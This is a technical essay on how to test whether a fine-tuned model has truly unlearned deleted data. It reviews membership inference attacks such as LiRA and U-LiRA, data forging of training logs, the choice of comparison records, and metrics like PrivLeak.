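An unlearned model can give the same kind of outputs as a retrained one while its parameters still hold traces of the deleted data. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, call this "pseudo-convergence". They found that further training can bring out differences between deleted data and data the model never saw. They tested eleven unlearning methods on image classifiers, and could tell with up to 90% accuracy whether a model had unlearned a given class of images. This was up to 1.9 times the accuracy of earlier attacks. For individual images, their accuracy was at most 1.12 times that of earlier attacks, so their evidence of hidden traces is much stronger for classes than for individual images.

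Xiao and colleagues also developed an unlearning method meant to remove these traces. Their attack did little better than chance against this method, though a different attack might still succeed.

If the company keeps fine-tuning its model on new messages, that training may reactivate content that the unlearning method only suppressed, even without an attacker. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes this risk in its benchmark. It reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model creates a greater privacy risk than quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. The company should therefore say whether its claim covers only the model it tested or later versions as well.

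To test the relearning claim, the tester needs a retrained model for comparison, as in Mandal and Gottwald's relearning test. Without one, the tester can't tell whether the model recovered the content or whether any model would have learned it from the new data.

### Whether forgetting is a property of the model or the procedure

All these tests examine finished models. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that examining a model cannot prove that its owner removed a record, because training with the record and training without it can produce the same parameters.

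Their argument depends on how each training step works. The training algorithm takes a small group of records, called a minibatch, works out how each record would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Different minibatches can have nearly the same average. A dishonest company could therefore replace every minibatch in the training log that contains the deleted record with one that doesn't but produces almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The forged log leaves out the record but still leads to the model the company already has. If unlearning only means having parameters that training without the record could produce, the company has unlearned the record without changing the model.

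Larger minibatches make forging easier. Let σ² be the variance of the change that a single record produces, summed over all parameters, and let b be the number of records in a minibatch. Averaging reduces the variance to σ²/b, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives

P(a minibatch's step is ε or more away from the mean step) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

Two steps that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. Two random minibatches are more likely to meet this condition as b grows. Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits. With minibatches of 1,000 images, a random search found replacements that reproduced the logged parameters to within about 0.000001.

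"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is a property of the procedure used. On this view, the only auditable claim a model's owner can make is that they used a particular algorithm, and that algorithm has to allow outside scrutiny.

Later researchers have disputed how practical forging is. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated identical training steps to measure the small numerical errors that hardware and software introduce. The errors from published forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with the log could detect the forgeries. Thudi and colleagues had acknowledged that their forgeries might not pass every check, and they expected an arms race between forging and verification. *zkUnlearner* (2025) continues that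 race with cryptographic proofs designed to resist two known forging methods. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyses the limits of forging mathematically, and its results agree with the finding that forgeries are detectable.

A step-by-step check also makes forging look easier than it is. The verifier starts each step from the parameters recorded in the log, so errors in earlier steps do not affect later ones. If the verifier instead reran the forged minibatches from the beginning, small errors could build up and produce a different model.

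But these checks all require the training log, and a customer or outside auditor often has only the released model. If unlearning is defined purely by procedure, they have to trust the company's account of what it did. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects on similar grounds to definitions based on a retrained model, calling them "generally not auditable". It proposes a condition on the model's outputs that a tester can check statistically.

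The forging argument limits what a tester can prove from a model, but the tester can still find evidence against the company's claim. If the released model reproduces a twelve-digit account number that appeared only in a deleted message, the customer has strong evidence that the model retains the number, whatever the log contains. If the model doesn't reproduce the number, the customer knows only that this attempt to extract it failed.

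An auditor who has the company's cooperation can test the procedure directly. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) run training and unlearning many times, randomly choosing which batches of data to train on and then unlearn, and try to infer each choice from the unlearned model. Their audit did not contradict the guarantees of the two mathematically certified methods they tested, but it found substantial leakage from methods without guarantees, such as raising the loss on the forget set. Passing such an audit does not prove a guarantee. It also doesn't show that the company used the audited procedure on the model it released, and Thudi and colleagues say this requires separate verification.

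### The average record or every record

The guarantees that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audit apply to every possible forget set. For any set S of possible models, unlearning has to satisfy

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same condition with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, whichever records the company deletes. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) uses the term "worst-case" for a definition of this kind, which must hold for every training set and every forget set of a given size.

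A membership attack's success rate, by contrast, is an average over the forget set. An average may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two unlearning methods leaks less overall. But a claim about the average record can be true even if ten of the company's 1,000 messages are fully exposed.

One exposed message is enough to refute a claim about every message. Confirming such a claim is much harder, because a tester who checks a sample may miss the exposed messages, and one who checks all 1,000 has still tried only certain attacks. The exposed messages can also differ between training runs. In the 2025 experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the attack's result for a text could change with the random seed, so a test on another run of the same procedure may miss messages that the released model exposes.

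The company could claim less, for example that an attacker who sees only the model's outputs can identify at most 1% of the deleted messages. That might suit a report on the forget set as a whole, but the company told each customer that the model no longer retains that customer's messages. If ten customers each have one exposed message, the company has told those ten something false.

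## Choosing the records to compare with

An attack AUC of 0.5 means that the forget set scores no higher or lower overall than the comparison records. This supports a claim of forgetting only if the comparison records score as the forget set would if the model had never trained on it. Hayes and colleagues ensure this in the membership game by drawing both sets of records from the same distribution. Real held-out records may come from a different period or source, and a model may predict them better or worse for reasons unrelated to training.

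Suppose the company's held-out messages are mostly short, formulaic enquiries, which any language model predicts well, while the deleted messages are long complaints. The attack might then have an AUC of 0.40 even on a model retrained without the deleted messages. Now suppose unlearning leaves a trace that raises the score of every deleted message by 0.36 standard deviations. If the scores are normal with equal spread, the AUC rises to 0.50 and the company reports success, whereas well-matched held-out messages would have given an AUC of 0.60.

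### A retrained model that fails the test

Gulati and Wunder checked their comparison records by attacking models that had never been fine-tuned on the forget set. They used two collections of text, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (excerpts from books), and two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They ran each of the four combinations with three different random seeds. In each run they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 texts, then did an exact retraining that left out a forget set of 200. They compared the forget set with 300 texts not used for fine-tuning. If the comparison is valid, the AUC for the retrained models should be close to 0.5.

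| Average AUC after exact retraining | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, a tester who expected 0.5 would have wrongly concluded that exact retraining had failed to remove the data. The comparison texts caused the error. Both collections label each text by whether language models probably saw it in their original training. Gulati and Wunder took the forget and retain sets from the texts labelled as seen, and the comparison texts from those labelled as unseen. In BookMIA, these are different kinds of book. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) explain in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that the "seen" excerpts come from books that GPT-3 had memorized, and the "unseen" ones from books first published in 2023 or later.

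Gulati and Wunder then replaced the comparison texts for Qwen with 300 unused excerpts from the same pool as the forget set. They kept the same retrained models and deleted excerpts, and the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

Checking the base model would not have revealed the problem. Before any fine-tuning, the AUC between the two groups of texts was about 0.46 on both collections, within the range that Gulati and Wunder accept as chance. The groups separated only after fine-tuning on the retain set. A likely explanation is that the retain set contained other excerpts from the same books as the forget set, so fine-tuning made the deleted excerpts easier to predict but helped less with the newer books.

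With the original comparison texts, a chance-level AUC of 0.50 would have been a bad sign, because it would have meant that the unlearned Qwen model scored the deleted excerpts very differently from a retrained one. Under the equal-spread normal model, moving the AUC from the retrained model's 0.257 to 0.50 requires shifting every forget-set score by 0.92 standard deviations.

The evidence for this diagnosis is limited. Gulati and Wunder tried the replacement only after seeing the failure, and only with Qwen. Every BookMIA text reached the 512-token limit and almost no ArxivMIA text did, so length may explain part of the difference between the collections. Gulati and Wunder also used only small models, one fine-tuning method and one attack score. But a single clear failure of exact retraining is enough to show that a tester can't assume that a model that has forgotten will score 0.5.

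### Checking that the model still works

An unlearning method can reach chance by ruining the model, even when the comparison records are good. Alternating updates on the forget set and the retain set reached chance this way at four settings on ArxivMIA. With the replacement excerpts from BookMIA, an aggressive version of the same method had an attack AUC of 0.501, but training had collapsed in two of the three runs, and all three models had lost too much accuracy in predicting ordinary text.

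Gulati and Wunder therefore add two requirements. One concerns the *targeted shift*, which compares the change in loss on a set of records with the change that exact retraining causes on the forget set:

targeted shift = (loss after unlearning − loss before) / (rise in forget-set loss from exact retraining)

The shift must be at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set, and perplexity may rise by no more than 10% on the retain set and on held-out text. Repeating the original fine-tuning with a new random seed showed how much the loss moves when nothing is deleted, and the forget-set shift was about zero. Routine training on new records also produced shifts well below 0.5 on both collections.

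On ArxivMIA with Llama, where the comparison was valid, no tested setting of the three unlearning methods met all the requirements in any run. Averaging over runs would have hidden some of the failures. At one setting, the average shift and average perplexity were both acceptable, but only one of the three models met both requirements, and none passed the membership test.

### Records that differ by date or source

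The BookMIA problem is common in research on large language models because outsiders rarely have a random sample of text that a developer kept out of training. They often use text published after the model's training ended instead, which differs from the training text in topics and vocabulary. Das and colleagues measured how much this matters with "blind" classifiers, which classify records without querying the model. These classifiers did better than the best reported membership attacks on eight published test collections.

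The WikiMIA collection takes its training records from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its held-out records from pages about events after 2022. Das and colleagues extracted the dates in each text and guessed that the text was a training record if none of its dates was later than 2022. At an FPR of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of the training records, while the best attack on a model identified 43.2%. A classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%. On BookMIA, a word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.914, and still reached 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data.

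Closer matching reduces the problem but may not remove it. When researchers compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, a blind classifier still slightly outperformed the best attack, with a TPR of 2.7% against 2.5% at an FPR of 1%. For LAION-MI, a collection of captioned images, the designers chose held-out captions that were hard to distinguish from training captions on average. Das and colleagues still identified 8.9% of the training records at an FPR of 1%, using rare features of the captions. A tester who wants to measure the exposure of a few unusual records has to match those too.

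Cleaning the data can also create a difference between the two groups. Researchers sometimes remove held-out texts that closely resemble training texts, so that the held-out group contains only unfamiliar material. *CheckMIABench* (2026) points out that this changes only one group, and favours removing duplicates from both together.

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, define memorization as the causal effect that including a record in training has on its attack score. If a coin flip decides which records go into training, the comparison works like a randomized trial. If a tester instead collects training and non-training records afterwards, the comparison is an observational study, and a record's date may affect both its chance of being in the training data and its score.

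Statisticians can correct for such differences under two assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that among records with the same measured features, membership is effectively random. *Overlap* means that records with any given features could have been in either group. A strict date cutoff violates overlap when the date itself affects the score. If every deleted message is from before June and every held-out message is from after June, there are no held-out messages for estimating how a message from before June would score if the model had not been trained on it.

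Building the groups from a common source is safer. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) describes shuffling a pool of documents, assigning them to the training and held-out sets, and checking that a document's group cannot be predicted from its text alone. When random assignment is no longer possible, testers can match records on several features at once, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) does for text quality, date range and wording.

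### Why the AUC can be wrong in both directions

Unlearning can fail in either direction, because an attacker whose guesses are wrong more often than chance can reverse them. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, distinguishes *under-unlearning*, where the loss on deleted text is still too low, from *over-unlearning*, where the method has pushed the loss too high.

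In one test, BBC news articles were randomly divided into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set. The starting language model was released before the articles appeared, so it could not have already seen them. The Min-K% Prob attack scores a text by its least likely tokens. The AUC was calculated in the opposite direction from usual, so a value near 0 means that the attack clearly identifies the forget set as training text. The original model had an AUC of about 0, and the retrained model had 0.47.

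The AUC was about 0.98 after unlearning with the method that raises the loss on deleted articles and lowers it on retained ones. An attacker who knew whether high or low scores indicated deleted articles could identify them almost as well as before. A tester who only checked that the AUC had moved away from the original model's value would have counted this as a great success.

### Measuring the gap to a retrained model

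Lee and colleagues measure leakage relative to the retrained model, since its AUC may not be exactly 0.5. Their measure, PrivLeak, is

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

usually given as a percentage. With their direction of scoring, large negative values indicate under-unlearning and large positive values over-unlearning. They treat values from −5% to 5% as acceptable. PrivLeak is still in use: *GROM* (2026) reports a value of −0.22% on the benchmark's other collection, the Harry Potter books, which corresponds to an AUC gap of no more than about 0.002.

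Using PrivLeak is better than assuming that the AUC should be 0.5, but it doesn't fully correct for badly chosen comparison records. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) presents dividing by the retrained model's AUC as a way to account for how hard the two groups are to distinguish, but the same change in scores can produce very different PrivLeak values. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that unlearning leaves every forget-set score half a standard deviation higher than retraining would. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.50, the unlearned model's is 0.64 and PrivLeak is 28%. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.122, as for Llama on BookMIA, the unlearned model's is 0.21 and PrivLeak is 71%. Testers therefore can't compare PrivLeak values across collections unless the retrained models have similar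 AUCs.

A useless model can also get a good PrivLeak score. Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried on the news articles, simply raising the loss on the forget set came closest to zero, at 5.2%. That model scored zero on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep, compared with 55 for the original. *DUSK* (2025), another benchmark, adds a measure that compares the retain set with held-out records and checks whether the AUC is the same as in a retrained model. The two AUCs differ if unlearning has also made the retained text look unfamiliar.

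Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) warn in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that shifting the scale so that the retrained model's AUC becomes 0.5 can give misleading results. They propose a *SWAP test*, which cancels differences between the groups by design. The tester splits the data into a retain set and two equal-sized sets, F and T. In one run, the model trains on the retain set and F, then unlearns F. In the other, T takes the place of F. The tester attacks both unlearned models.

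Suppose the attack flags a share f of the records in F and a share t of the records in T. If F is the forget set, the attack's advantage is f − t, and if T is the forget set, it is t − f. With exact retraining, both runs train on the same retain set, so f and t have the same expected values in both runs and the average advantage is zero. This holds even if the records in F are much easier to predict than those in T. With two randomly chosen splits, the advantages do not cancel in this way, and Tu and colleagues prove that an attack can then have a high advantage even against retraining.

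In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, the quality score was 1 minus the strongest attack's advantage. Exact retraining scored at least 0.99, as it should, but an ordinary model with no unlearning still scored 0.587, partly because the attacks were weak. The SWAP test corrects for the comparison records but not for weak attacks. It also requires training on the held-out records in one of the runs, so it evaluates an unlearning procedure rather than a model that a company has already released.

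### Whether deleted records should look like unseen ones

Sun and colleagues object to the whole comparison. They argue that training moves the model towards its training records, unlearning moves it away from the forget set, and held-out records have no effect on it. Deleted records would then be a third kind of record, and an attack that learned to separate training records from held-out ones may misclassify them. A tester may mistake that error for forgetting.

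This reasonably describes methods that raise the loss on the forget set, and the over-unlearning in *MUSE* is an example. But Sun and colleagues also call the mismatch unavoidable, which is not true of exact retraining. A retrained model was never trained to raise its loss on the forget set, and if that set is a random sample, its records have the same distribution as held-out records from the same source. The paper's proof doesn't show that the mismatch is unavoidable. It adds a term for the mismatch to an upper bound on the attack's error, and a higher bound does not mean that the actual error is higher.

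Their alternative, SMI, estimates what share of the forget set the model treats as unseen. It looks at the model's internal features and assumes that

features of deleted records ≈ (1 − ρ) × features of training records + ρ × features of held-out records

where the features stand for their whole distributions and ρ is the share forgotten. This assumption conflicts with their own argument. If unlearning turns deleted records into a third kind of record, no mixture of the other two kinds will describe them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, and found that faked unlearning could push the estimate of ρ far above 1, which is impossible for a share.

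The better of the two versions of SMI estimated that image classifiers retrained without a random 5% or 10% of the data had forgotten about 90% to 94% of the removed images, when the correct answer is 100%. A tester who took these figures literally would conclude that the models still remembered 6% to 10% of images they had never trained on. The estimates for approximate unlearning methods were much lower, from 33% to 78%, so SMI may be useful for ranking methods. But the tester would still need a retrained model to know what value to expect from complete forgetting. SMI also needs about 20 deleted records per class and can't show whether a particular customer's message is exposed.

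Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, also try to avoid needing a retrained model. They split a group of records into two halves and measure how strongly the model's responses to the halves depend on each other, since training on records together should create this dependence. They then check whether the forget set's dependence is closer to that of known training records or known held-out ones. On retrained image classifiers, where they knew the correct answers, their F1 score (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 for groups of 400 images and from 0.73 to 1.00 for groups of 2,000. The method still requires well-chosen held-out records, and it produces one result for the whole group.

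### A procedure for choosing comparison records

If the company can afford to retrain, it can check the comparison directly. Gulati and Wunder suggest doing this for a representative set of deletions, to validate a test that the company can then use on cheaper unlearning methods. The company would proceed as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, remove duplicates from the whole pool of messages and set aside a random sample that will never enter training.
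2. When customers request deletions, choose messages from this sample that match the deleted ones in date, product, language and length. People who ask for deletion may write different kinds of messages from other customers, so a random sample may not match. If a customer's other messages remain in the retain set, the matching held-out messages should also come from customers with messages in the retain set.
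3. Train a classifier to distinguish the two groups from the text alone, and test it on messages it has not seen. If it does better than chance, find out what gives the groups away and match them again.
4. Retrain without the forget set, using several random seeds, and attack the retrained models. If the AUC is clearly different from 0.5, reject the comparison before looking at the unlearned model's score. Check any replacement on new messages or new training runs, so that the company doesn't simply keep trying until it gets 0.5.
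5. Attack the unlearned model, and report its AUC beside those of the original and retrained models, along with the changes in loss on the forget and retain sets and in perplexity.

If retraining is too expensive, the first three steps matter more, because the company has no direct way to discover a mismatch later. It could run the whole procedure on a smaller model or a sample of the data. Tu and colleagues found that image-classifier unlearning methods ranked the same on smaller datasets. This gives some support for small trials, but it doesn't show that a comparison valid for a small model is valid for a large one.

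The company could also run the attack on a model trained on entirely different data, as *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does, and count only the difference between the two results as leakage. A model fine-tuned on similar messages from another source would be a better test than the base model, because Gulati and Wunder's results show that testing the base model can miss a mismatch that fine-tuning reveals.

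If the company set no messages aside before fine-tuning, it has to compare with messages that arrived later. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) proposes learning how attack scores depend on the content of held-out records, then using that relationship to estimate the scores of unseen records that resemble the training data. This works only if the relationship also holds for the older messages. If products or customers have changed so much that the later messages contain nothing like the deleted ones, the company has no basis for the estimate. It should then report the AUC of 0.50 as inconclusive, since it doesn't know what AUC the attack would get on a model that had forgotten the messages.

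## Choosing an attack whose failure means something

With well-matched comparison records, an attack AUC of 0.50 means that this attack could not distinguish the deleted messages from messages the model never trained on, but a stronger attack might. The company's attack ranks messages by loss and applies the same threshold to all of them, which makes it a *population attack*. A *per-record attack* uses a separate decision rule for each record and can find deleted records in models where a population attack finds almost none.

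### Why one threshold for all records is weak

A record's loss depends on how hard the record is to predict as well as on whether the model trained on it. An error log full of product codes might have a loss of 3.6 even though the model has memorized part of it, while a thank-you note that wasn't in the training data might have a loss of 1.15. A threshold high enough to flag the log as training data would also flag the note and almost every other ordinary message.

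Carlini and colleagues showed the problem by training 1,024 classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each picture, they compared the loss in models that had trained on it with the loss in those that had not. Some pictures were hard to classify when left out but easy once the model had trained on them, and others kept a fairly high loss even after training. A single loss threshold can't tell whether a model trained on a picture for both kinds.

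Setting a separate threshold for each class of picture raised the AUC by about 2% but did not help at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, setting one for each picture raised the share of training pictures that the attack caught from 0.0% to 1.7%.

### How LiRA builds a rule for each record

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the likelihood ratio attack or *LiRA*, goes further and estimates the whole range of scores that each record could get. It has four steps:

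1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that each record is in the training set of half of them. The same reference models then serve for every record.
2. Compute the record's score under each reference model. For an image classifier, take the probability p that the model gives to the correct class and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a normal curve, which raw losses do not.
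3. Fit one normal curve to the scores from models that trained on the record (the "in" curve) and another to the scores from models that did not (the "out" curve).
4. Compute the record's score under the tested model, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve.

A ratio of 10 means the score is ten times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it didn't. Ranking records by this ratio approximates the best possible attack that uses only the score, but the approximation is only as good as the fit of the two curves.

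Assuming a normal curve lets the tester use a modest number of models to judge how rare an extreme score is. Without that assumption, the tester can't tell from 128 "out" scores whether a score would occur once in 1,000 models or once in 100,000. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the rescaling and the normal curves together raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 1.7% to 5.6%. When the attack also scored the mirrored and shifted copies of each picture that the models had seen in training, the TPR rose to 8.4%.

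The best score depends on the kind of model. When Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a language model in 2025, the attack had an AUC of 0.678 with the loss as the score, but only 0.576 with the average of the model's logits (the raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities).

### Adapting LiRA to unlearning

LiRA's "in" curve describes models that trained on a record and were not changed afterwards. Unlearning may move the record's loss only part of the way back to its level in a model that never trained on the record, or past that level. U-LiRA, the version Hayes et al. used in 2024, therefore builds the "in" curve from reference models that trained on the record and then unlearned it with the method under test. The "out" curve still comes from models that never trained on the record. Kurmanji et al. and Pawelczyk et al. had earlier adapted LiRA in similar ways.

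The table shows three of the company's deleted messages, with invented numbers. It gives each curve's mean loss, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Message | Models that unlearned it | Models that never trained on it | Loss in the tested model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error log | 3.5 (0.25) | 4.0 (0.2) | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Thank-you note | 1.2 (0.1) | 1.2 (0.1) | 1.15 | 1.0 |
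| Complaint | 2.9 (0.25) | 2.2 (0.2) | 2.8 | 66 |

The height of a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ at a loss of x is

height = exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

For the error log, the "in" curve has a height of 1.47 at 3.6 and the "out" curve 0.27, a ratio of about 5.5. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the message was in the forget set is 5.5 / (5.5 + 1), or 85%. The probability stays at 50% for the thank-you note, because its two curves are identical, and is 99% for the complaint.

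A loss threshold would rank these messages in nearly the opposite order. The thank-you note has by far the lowest loss, so it would look most like a training record, even though it is the only one of the three with no trace left in the model after unlearning.

The complaint also shows why the "in" models need to go through unlearning. The model's loss on the complaint is higher than it would be if the model had never trained on it. Suppose models that trained on the complaint and didn't unlearn it have a mean loss of 1.5 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under plain LiRA, a loss of 2.8 would then be about 10,000 times likelier under the "out" curve, and the attack would classify the complaint, with high confidence, as text the model had never trained on.

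The tester also has to choose which models provide the "out" curve. Using models that unlearned *other* records tests the membership claim, because both curves then include any general damage from unlearning. Using models retrained without the forget set tests the stricter retraining claim, but the attack may then succeed only because unlearning made the model worse at predicting all text, which wouldn't help anyone tell deleted messages from held-out ones.

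### What U-LiRA found that a weaker attack missed

In 2024 Hayes and colleagues showed that the choice of attack can change whether an unlearning method appears to work. They trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then applied unlearning to each model 40 times, each time with a different forget set of 200 images, to produce 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these as reference models and the other half as targets. For every image under attack, they had 128 reference models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

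They compared U-LiRA with the strongest population attack they could find. That attack had an unusual advantage because it learned its rule from correctly labelled forget-set and held-out images scored by the target model. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which many papers would report as successful forgetting. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the population attack was right 55% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right about 60% to 65%.

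The averages also hid differences between images. Every unlearning method made some forget-set images easier to identify than before unlearning. Several methods also made retained images easier to identify, probably because those methods continue to train on the retain set. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, did this to nearly 70% of the retained images.

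U-LiRA can still be wrong about a single record. Hayes and colleagues chose an image that U-LiRA usually identified easily and used it to test 100 models that had unlearned that image. The models differed only in the order of their training data. For ten of them, U-LiRA wrongly classified the image as one the model had never trained on.

They also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it for 15 epochs (passes over the data) on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own: 100 random strings, 100 answers containing private information and 100 false answers. The model memorized all 300. They then made it unlearn one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or above for the private information and the false answers, while the population attack made unlearning look much more successful. On the random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after two epochs of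 unlearning. With more unlearning it rose again to 100%, because the loss on the strings had become unusually high.

The PaLM 2 result is weaker evidence of exposure than the image result. The "out" models had trained on none of the 300 extra examples and had never gone through unlearning, whereas the "in" models had unlearned 100 of the examples and kept the other 200. U-LiRA could therefore have succeeded partly by detecting the 200 kept examples or general damage from unlearning. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to give *any* random string a high loss. Their experiment shows that the unlearned models were easy to distinguish from models that never had the data, but not that someone with one unlearned model could pick out the deleted examples with 80% accuracy.

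Hayes and colleagues tried to design an unlearning method that would withstand their attack, U-LiRA. The method stopped unlearning each random string once the string's probability had fallen to the level expected in a model that had never trained on it. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of the strings the method had already finished unlearning.

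The audits by Sarmasarkar and colleagues have since found leakage from methods without guarantees too. RULI, a per-record attack from 2025, focuses on the records the model is most likely to have memorized.

### What strong attacks cost on language models

LiRA with 256 reference models takes 256 times as much compute as training the model under test. That is manageable for a small image classifier that trains in minutes, but few testers have enough compute to do it for a large language model. Most attacks on language models therefore use no reference models, and they often do little better than chance. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues investigated whether those attacks fail because they are weak or because there is little to find.

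They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of a large collection of web text. LiRA clearly beat chance, but not by much. When they trained each model for one epoch on the amount of text usually recommended for its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was only 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%, so adding more would probably not have raised it much.

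None of these models had unlearned anything, yet one of the strongest attacks available scored only 0.553 on the largest model. A fall to 0.50 after unlearning would therefore be a change of only 0.053.

The attack works better when the model trains on the same data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. The company's fine-tuning is probably closer to the ten-epoch case, since developers often fine-tune for several epochs.

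Decisions about individual texts often changed with the random seed. For many training texts, the chance that LiRA would correctly identify them was close to 50%, and it varied with a standard deviation of 0.14 on average. A customer who asks about one message can't rely on the result from a single model, even when the attack uses 128 reference models.

The company would need less compute to train reference models than someone testing a model trained from scratch, because its reference models can all start from the same base model. If its fine-tuning were as short as Gulati and Wunder's, at 150 optimiser steps, 128 reference models would take 19,200 steps, plus the unlearning. The reference models would learn the deleted messages, so the company would have to destroy those models after the test.

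### Cheaper attacks and what they give up

The simplest way to save money is to run LiRA with fewer reference models. A handful of scores is too few to estimate each record's spread reliably, so Carlini and colleagues recommend using one shared spread for all records when there are fewer than 64 models. Each record keeps its own means, but the attack loses information about records whose scores vary unusually widely or narrowly.

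A second option, *offline* LiRA, trains only the "out" models and checks whether the tested model's score is surprisingly high for a model that never trained on the record. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it had a TPR of 7.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% for the full attack. The company would not have to retrain on the deleted messages or run the unlearning method on any reference model. But it would also have to look for surprisingly low scores, or it would miss the over-forgotten complaint.

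RMIA, an attack by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, gets more out of a few reference models by also comparing each record with other records. It first computes

r(x) = tested model's confidence in x / reference models' average confidence in x

The attack score is then the share of comparison records z for which r(x) is at least γ times r(z), where the tester chooses γ. A record scores high if its confidence has risen more than that of most other records.

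In the 2025 experiments by Hayes and colleagues, RMIA did better than LiRA with four reference models (AUC 0.643 against 0.594). The two were about equal with 16. With 64, LiRA was ahead (0.678 against 0.658), and RMIA had stopped improving. RMIA also needs a large comparison set. With 10,000 comparison records, its score can take only about 10,000 different values, so it can't work well at false-positive rates much below 1 in 10,000. The company has only 1,000 held-out messages, so RMIA's limit would be about 1 in 1,000.

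In 2023, Bertran and colleagues proposed a membership attack that uses *quantile regression* instead of reference models. The tester scores held-out records with the tested model, then trains one regression model to predict a high quantile of the score from a record's features. For a target FPR of 1%, the regression model predicts the score that only 1% of similar held-out records would exceed. The attack flags any record that scores above its own predicted threshold.

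This adjusts for difficulty as far as the features capture it. But two messages with the same features get the same threshold, even if training affects them very differently, and the attack uses no information about how unlearned records behave. It also uses up held-out records. If the company trained the regression on 500 of its held-out messages, only about five of them would lie above the 99% quantile, too few to learn how the threshold varies between kinds of message. Only the other 500 would be left for measuring the FPR.

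### The objection that strong attacks assume too much

LiRA's critics argue that it looks powerful because researchers test it under conditions that real attackers rarely have. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with 256 reference models on classifiers trained in three ways. The first followed the original LiRA experiments. The second added techniques that prevent *overfitting*, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The third also started from a model already trained on a large image collection. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

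| Training | Accuracy on new images | LiRA's AUC | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR | Offline LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 0.765 | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 0.658 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Less overfitting, pre-trained | 97.0% | 0.566 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The better models were much harder to attack. Jebreel and colleagues also objected that researchers usually set the threshold using the tested model's scores on records whose membership they know, information an outside attacker doesn't have. When the threshold came from the reference models instead, the actual FPR often missed its target. Jebreel and colleagues also assumed that only 1% of candidate records were in the training set, whereas most studies assume half. At a target FPR of 0.001%, on average, 95% of flagged images were then training images for the original set-up, compared with 49% for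 the pre-trained models.

Their last criticism is that LiRA's results vary between runs. When they ran the whole experiment 12 times with different random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once, but only 367 of them every time. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was more stable, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs. They conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by risk than at picking out a small set of vulnerable ones.

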